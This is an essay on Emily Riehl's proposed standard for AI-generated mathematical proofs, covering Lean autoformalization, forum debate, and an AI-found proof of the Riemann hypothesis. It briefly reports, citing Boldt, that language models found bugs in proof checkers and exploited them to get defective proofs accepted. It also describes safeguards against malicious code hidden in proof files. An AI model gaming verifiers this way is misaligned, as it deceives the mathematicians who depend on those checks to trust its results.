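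Shulman thought AI could remove the tedium. He imagined a program that would read a proof in mathematical English, or even a high-level sketch, and write the formal version. If that failed, it would explain the proof assistant's error messages in ordinary language, so the author could learn what went wrong without seeing the syntax. This is a good answer to Baez's first complaint, but it probably makes the last one worse, since it would also make formalization painless for someone with a thousand boring theorems. Baez is right that the stakes of mathematical errors are low compared with falling bridges. But the ∞-groupoids paper suggests that "eventually" can be a long time, and the delay harms other mathematicians.

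### Formalizing the delicate part

Riehl's position lies between routine formalization and Baez's refusal. In November 2025 she wrote in Buzzard's thread that authors sometimes leave readers too much of the work, and that some of the burden should shift back to authors as mathematical writing becomes easier to produce. She suggested that they supply a formalization of "the most delicate arguments" rather than write longer papers, which would free the prose for higher-level ideas. The day before, Tao had described a similar approach, in which authors formalize one intricate part of a paper, take the preparatory lemmas as axioms, and justify those lemmas in the traditional way by citing the literature. Riehl agreed that this makes sense in many cases.

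Formalizing only the delicate arguments would avoid most of the work she measured, because the author need not formalize all the background first. It also suits Scholze's situation, where the author knew which proof worried him. But it is hard to know which arguments are delicate. Voevodsky's faulty lemma got through because it resembled arguments that experts already trusted, and an author choosing what to formalize might well have skipped it. Assuming lemmas without formalizing their proofs is also risky, because the version typed into Lean may be slightly stronger than the one in the cited paper. Partial formalization does at least force the author to write down exactly which results the argument assumes.

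### Fermat in eleven days

In Leiden, Riehl concluded that frontier proofs can be formalized, "but only with monumental human effort via large-scale collaborations". One of her examples was Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which began in 2024 and was expected to take years. *Challenges in (auto)formalizing category theory* (Riehl, 2025) quotes Buzzard from November of that year: "no AI system is anywhere near useful to me right now."

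In August 2026 a team of AI agents finished the job in 11 days. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and proved the 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. Early attempts failed when the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded with a platform that tracked which theorems depended on which. People occasionally suggested priorities, but according to Anthropic's technical report on the project, they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Buzzard now calls the work an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement".

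The classification of finite simple groups, the list of basic building blocks for all finite groups, followed two months later. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, on the project's website, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say they found a problem in a published argument for one of the main steps and proved that step another way.

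So even the longest proofs no longer take monumental human effort to formalize. The kind of coding that took Riehl and Carneiro three months now takes far less human time. Missing background is also a much smaller obstacle, since the agents formalized what they needed along the way. They can also handle a good deal of invisible mathematics. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a separate project on the same classification, led from Tsinghua University, in which an AI system formalized four key theorems in about seven months. The system had to restore conditions that authors had stated earlier and then left out, and to reconcile conflicting definitions in two classic works.

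People still have to read the theorem statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually easy case, because its statement is one line about whole numbers, and a program confirmed that this statement matched the version in Mathlib. Nobody has to read the 13 million lines to believe it. In category theory, Riehl says, the definitions and theorem statements are hard and the proofs are easy, so an agent that writes proofs quickly saves an expert reader much less work.

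Review for a shared library is also slow because people do it. Reviewing 2,240 lines for Mathlib took almost six months, and the Fermat proof is about 5,800 times as long. Riehl asked in the same talk whether it would be worth a monumental effort to formalize "a surely unreadable proof". Formalization no longer takes that effort, but the proof would still be unreadable, and Anthropic itself says that a formal proof should not replace an exposition people can understand.

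The concentration and forced clarity that Riehl described come from doing the formalizing oneself, so an author who hands the work to an agent loses most of these benefits. Joseph Myers made a related point about libraries in Buzzard's thread. People who build Mathlib learn why one definition works better than another, and he worried that an AI might produce a thousand proofs from an awkward definition. A person would probably get fed up much sooner and fix the definition.

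## What does Riehl demand of a proof written by AI?

Riehl's worry about AI starts with its prose. In *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, Riehl writes that top "reasoning" models produce a lot of mathematical text that is pretty good, "and all of it looks good". This makes errors hard for an editor to catch. One minor error can reverse the conclusion of a long argument, and a referee who skips whatever looks routine may never read the line that contains it.

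She has met such errors in her own field. Her 2025 Scientific American essay, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, reports that chatbots tend to be correct on standard topics but "subtly wrong at the cutting edge". Every model she asked answered as if idempotents behave in ∞-categories as they do in ordinary ones. An idempotent is an arrow e that has the same effect done twice as done once, so that e ∘ e = e. An ordinary category requires only this equation, but an ∞-category requires a path from e ∘ e to e, then further paths showing that the first is compatible with itself, and so on without end. Some of the ordinary theorems fail there, though an argument copied from the ordinary case would still read well.

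Her slides also include a much cruder failure. A student asked Google's Gemini whether the orthogonal matrices form a subspace of the vector space of all square matrices. A matrix Q is orthogonal when its transpose is its inverse, so that Q<sup>T</sup>Q = I. With a semicolon between rows, the 2 × 2 orthogonal matrices are

> [s, −t; t, s] and [s, t; t, −s], with s<sup>2</sup> + t<sup>2</sup> = 1.

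A subspace has to contain the zero matrix, the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of a member. Gemini answered that the orthogonal matrices form a subspace and claimed that they meet all three conditions, but they meet none. The zero matrix is not orthogonal because 0<sup>T</sup>0 is 0, not I. The identity matrix I is orthogonal, but I + I = 2I is not, since (2I)<sup>T</sup>(2I) = 4I, and this example disproves the claims about both sums and multiples. Gemini had defined "subspace" and "orthogonal" correctly before giving the wrong answer. The same answer would have been right for the symmetric matrices, which may be why it sounds plausible.

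That example is now out of date. Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, lists three famous conjectures that language models settled between May and July 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture in algebraic geometry, which turned out to be false. But Boldt still described the subtle errors as common in August.

In her essay, Riehl uses "vibe proving" to mean chatting with a model about a conjecture, which she has been tempted to try. In her talks, she uses it for a threat to the literature, in which people prompt a model for a proof and publish the result without the expertise or effort to check it. Daniel Litt said on Science Friday that in September 2025 about 12 preprints mentioned the Hodge conjecture, which carries a million-dollar prize, in the title or abstract. As far as he could tell, 11 of them were AI-generated nonsense.

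### The norm, part by part

Riehl's response is a norm for original mathematics produced by an AI system. An artificially generated text "will not be considered as a proof unless" it meets these conditions:

- The text is in natural language and comes with "a computer formalization of all definitions, theorems, and proofs".
- The proof assistant has accepted the formalization.
- "Human expert referees have vetted both the formalization and the paired text."

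The proof assistant catches subtle errors. The referees check that the formal definitions and statements mean what they should, which no kernel can do, and the paired text gives people something to understand. Someone also has to compare the text with the formalization, because they may contain different arguments. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, a claimed solution to a prize problem about fluids. They show that the accompanying Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so the Lean check is not a reason to trust the written argument.

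Riehl states the norm in the same words in three talks. In *Testing Artificial Mathematical Intelligence*, she sets it among a long series of tests for whether a machine is doing meaningful mathematics. The judges of one of these, the "original proof test", are the proof assistant, the maintainers of the formal library, and the referees and editors of a journal with experience of formalizations. She repeats the norm in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* and in her May 2026 talk in Gothenburg. Each time, she concedes that high standards will frustrate progress in the near term, but argues that they will make AI more reliable in the long run.

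### Why ask more of a machine?

Riehl deliberately sets a higher standard for AI than for people. She said on Science Friday that mathematicians have a strong norm against posting a proof they don't believe. A language model has no beliefs, she said, so nobody can hold it to that norm. In her view, if it produces a large proof that is hard to understand, it "has not finished its job" and should also supply an explanation, preferably one that a proof assistant can start to check.

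This explanation needs amending, because a person usually posts the AI's proof and may well believe it. The people behind the Hodge preprints perhaps did. Belief protects the literature only because mathematicians normally have to work for it. A mathematician who has spent a year on a proof has also spent much of that year trying to break it, whereas prompting lets someone believe a proof without doing any of that work. Autoformalization has since made formal proofs easy to produce as well, which leaves human vetting as the laborious part of the norm. A formalization still shows that the logic is right, but it no longer shows that anyone made an effort.

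Boldt, who proposes similar rules, answers the complaint of unfairness more bluntly. He argues that authors who report AI results already do substantially less work than other mathematicians, so they can carry a higher "burden of proof", and that this protects referees from a flood of quick, low-quality papers.

### Objections on the Lean forum

Riehl called the proposal provocative but said she was "happy to defend" it. In November 2025, the mathematician Timothy Chow asked in Buzzard's thread what counts as an "AI system". Mathematicians have published computer-assisted proofs for decades, and Doron Zeilberger has long listed his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. Someone pointed out that the proposal covers only "text", which would exempt a program like Mathematica. Chow replied that formulas are text too, and that an argument's origin shouldn't matter if people have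 properly vetted it.

Chow had a real case in mind, a prize-winning proof of the q-TSPP conjecture, which is a formula for counting certain highly symmetric stacks of cubes. He had sat on the prize committee. The proof relied on a Mathematica notebook that required a paid licence to run, and Chow had to email one of the authors for a missing component. He asked whether the committee should have said that the proof was not a real one. Riehl answered that she had little experience with proofs of this kind and would rather hear how others vet them, which is fair but leaves his question open.

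Jason Rute asked about a more common case, in which an AI system finds a proof and the human author understands it. If journals refuse such a proof, will it just circulate as folklore? Riehl replied that it depends on how easy the argument is in retrospect, and that length is one sign of this. She said everyone might be happy with an ordinary written proof of a one-paragraph lemma, though if it is so simple, "why not just formalize it?" She considered a several-page argument a different matter. Her reply implicitly changes the norm, which now depends mostly on how hard the argument is for a reader to check, and much less on who or what wrote it. I think this is an improvement, though it would apply equally to a difficult proof by a person.

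Chow also objected that most people will lie about using AI if admitting it means months of fighting with a proof assistant and lying "gives me a free pass". Rute had already met a mathematician who got a key idea in his thesis from a language model and didn't want to say so, for fear of being looked down on. Terence Tao added that widespread secret use would make it harder for mathematicians to denounce bad AI papers by amateurs. Riehl did not respond to this point in the thread. Autoformalization has since weakened Chow's objection by removing most of the months of labour. But improvements in Lean won't remove the embarrassment that led the mathematician Rute met to hide his AI use.

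Tao supported Riehl's norm because he took it as a way to make sure that readers still get the insight people gain by struggling with a problem. They try strategies that fail and compare their ideas with earlier work, and some of what they learn shows in how they write the proof, even in the order of the steps or a change of notation. A machine-generated proof can be completely correct and still lack this "penumbra of additional insight". Chow, who had listened to Riehl's whole talk, thought she was mainly trying to keep out slop. Riehl accepted both readings.

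The norm doesn't specify who writes the paired text, however. If a model writes it, the text may contain no more insight than the formal proof. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivialities and rush through the new ideas. He also thinks a proof can be too polished, because smooth prose removes the apologetic remarks and unusually careful lemmas that show readers where the author had difficulty. So referees who vet the paired text would have to judge whether it teaches readers anything, which is harder than judging whether it is correct.

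Eric Vergo, a former Apple engineer who had moved into mathematics, endorsed the norm and then tested the optimism about Lean. Over about 100 hours, he had Claude write more than 3,000 lines of Lean about Chebyshev polynomials and roots of unity. The result came with documentation, a research paper and a handsome web page. The code compiled, but Vergo, who called himself "barely a mathematician", could not say whether it proved what it was supposed to. He warned that Mathlib's reviewers might soon face many such projects a day, and that Riehl's norm could add to their load.

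Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, suggested that each project put the statement of its main theorem in a file that imports only Mathlib, and the proof in a second file. A reviewer can then read the first file and let the computer check the rest. This is a good remedy where Mathlib already has the definitions, and Morrison limited the proposal to those cases.

### A policy with open questions

Clarke-Doane reads the norm as "a policy position" rather than an analysis of the word "proof". He finds it more interesting to ask which arguments mathematicians ought to accept than which ones fit their inherited standards. He distinguishes "Platonic" proofs, which show why a claim must be true, from "Aristotelian" ones, which a computer could check without reference to what the symbols mean. Most proofs of interest are only Platonic. In those terms, Riehl asks AI to supply both kinds together.

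The policy reading greatly weakens Chow's first objection, because a policy can work with a blurred boundary, as speed limits and plagiarism rules do. It makes his second objection more serious, because a policy that leads people to hide their AI use has failed on its own terms, whereas a definition isn't wrong just because people lie about meeting it.

In Gothenburg, Riehl also asked about areas of mathematics that are beyond the scope of formalization for now, and whether the community should support AI agents for many proof assistants rather than just one. She questioned whether anyone will want to read AI-generated formal proofs, and whether they might sometimes do more harm than good. Her own subject is an example of the first problem, since she considers the ∞-categorical Yoneda lemma out of reach in Lean for the foreseeable future. Taken literally, the norm would rule out AI-generated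 proofs in such areas, even if an expert had read and understood every line.

In the same talk, she described a use of AI that she does like. She wanted a counterexample about Kan extensions (a standard way to extend a functor to a larger category) for the new edition of her textbook. A model searching the literature gave her a lot of nonsense, including a reference to a nonexistent exercise in her own book. She worked out counterexamples herself instead and had Aristotle, an autoformalization agent from the company Harmonic, check them in Lean.

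Boldt's August 2026 proposal, like Riehl's, requires a formalization, though it need not be tidy enough for Mathlib. Boldt also wants a human to write the explanation, a point Riehl's wording leaves open. He wants authors to publish their prompts and the exact software they used, so that prompting does not become a secret art like alchemy. Vergo and Tao had discussed something similar on the forum. Tao had found one AI system's intermediate attempts in some ways more interesting than its final results.

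### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The hardest case for the norm arrived on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + ... where that sum converges and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers s. It states that

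> if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, ..., then the real part of s is 1/2.

This controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no readable proof. Torres reports that the written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressing "full confidence" that the proof is correct. They based this on four checks that Kevin Buzzard had set out on his blog eight days before the announcement.

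1. *Is the statement right?* Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof file.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, much as Morrison had suggested. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
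4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's kernel accepted it, as did several independent checkers in different programming languages. Two of these also carry a formal guarantee, which takes set theory for granted, that no false proof can get past them.

The fourth check matters more than it once did, because Boldt cites a case in which language models found bugs in proof checkers and exploited those bugs to get defective proofs accepted. The volunteers ran the checkers on an inert export, so malicious code hidden in the source files could not interfere. Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden "sorry".

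This is about as strong as evidence that a theorem is true can be. Riehl does not seem to have commented publicly on this proof, so the comparison below with her norm is this report's own.

| The norm asks for | The proof at the end of November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A formalization of everything | Yes |
| Acceptance by the proof assistant | Yes, and by independent checkers |
| Expert vetting of the formalization | The statement, yes; nobody has read the whole proof |
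| A paired text | No, only an incomplete guide |
| Expert vetting of the paired text | No |

The third row depends on what "vetted" means. In her 2025 essay, Riehl wrote that with a formal proof, a mathematician would only need to understand the terms in the statement. By that standard the experts have done enough, because the kernel is there to check the proof so that they don't have to read 17 million lines.

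The missing text is a clear failure, though people began working on it at once. Rubinstein's (2026) *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements without proving any of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one, which would still fill 6,000 pages at 50 lines a page.

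Read literally, Riehl's norm implies that the Riemann hypothesis has no proof yet. I don't think that can be right, because the theorem is proved and number theorists can safely use it. The norm makes more sense as a standard for when a piece of AI mathematics is finished, which is close to what Riehl said on the radio.

Her double standard also looks less secure because, on the day of the announcement, the proof that needed a more suspicious reader happened to be a human one. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, according to Torres, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

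### Does a proof have to give people insight?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than Riehl. They define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, and they conclude that the AI proofs do not qualify. They argue in part that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle anyone can check the proof.

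The Lean proof passes that test better than they allow. Dozens of people went back and checked it on their own machines with different software. They do have to trust the checking software, but someone who relies on a referee's report has to trust a person who has usually skipped some pages. The definition also oddly implies that a text that was not a proof in November could become one in March, without a word changing, just because somebody had understood it.

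They are right that something is missing. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard telling a reporter, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

In his August essay, Tao uses a better word, "incomplete", for a proof that no human can properly explain, even if a computer has verified it. He thanks Riehl for feedback on an early version of the lecture behind the essay. He thinks mathematics is moving from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance. Unless the profession changes its habits, he expects AI to generate proofs faster than anyone can verify them, write them up readably, referee them or work them into textbooks. He therefore wants the profession to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs.

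He also proposes a test that is easier to apply than Riehl's norm. Under this test, nobody should publish a result unless its authors show that they can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it. The test doesn't depend on who or what found the proof, so it avoids Chow's problem of where to draw the line. It would also be hard to fake, at least in front of an audience that asks questions.
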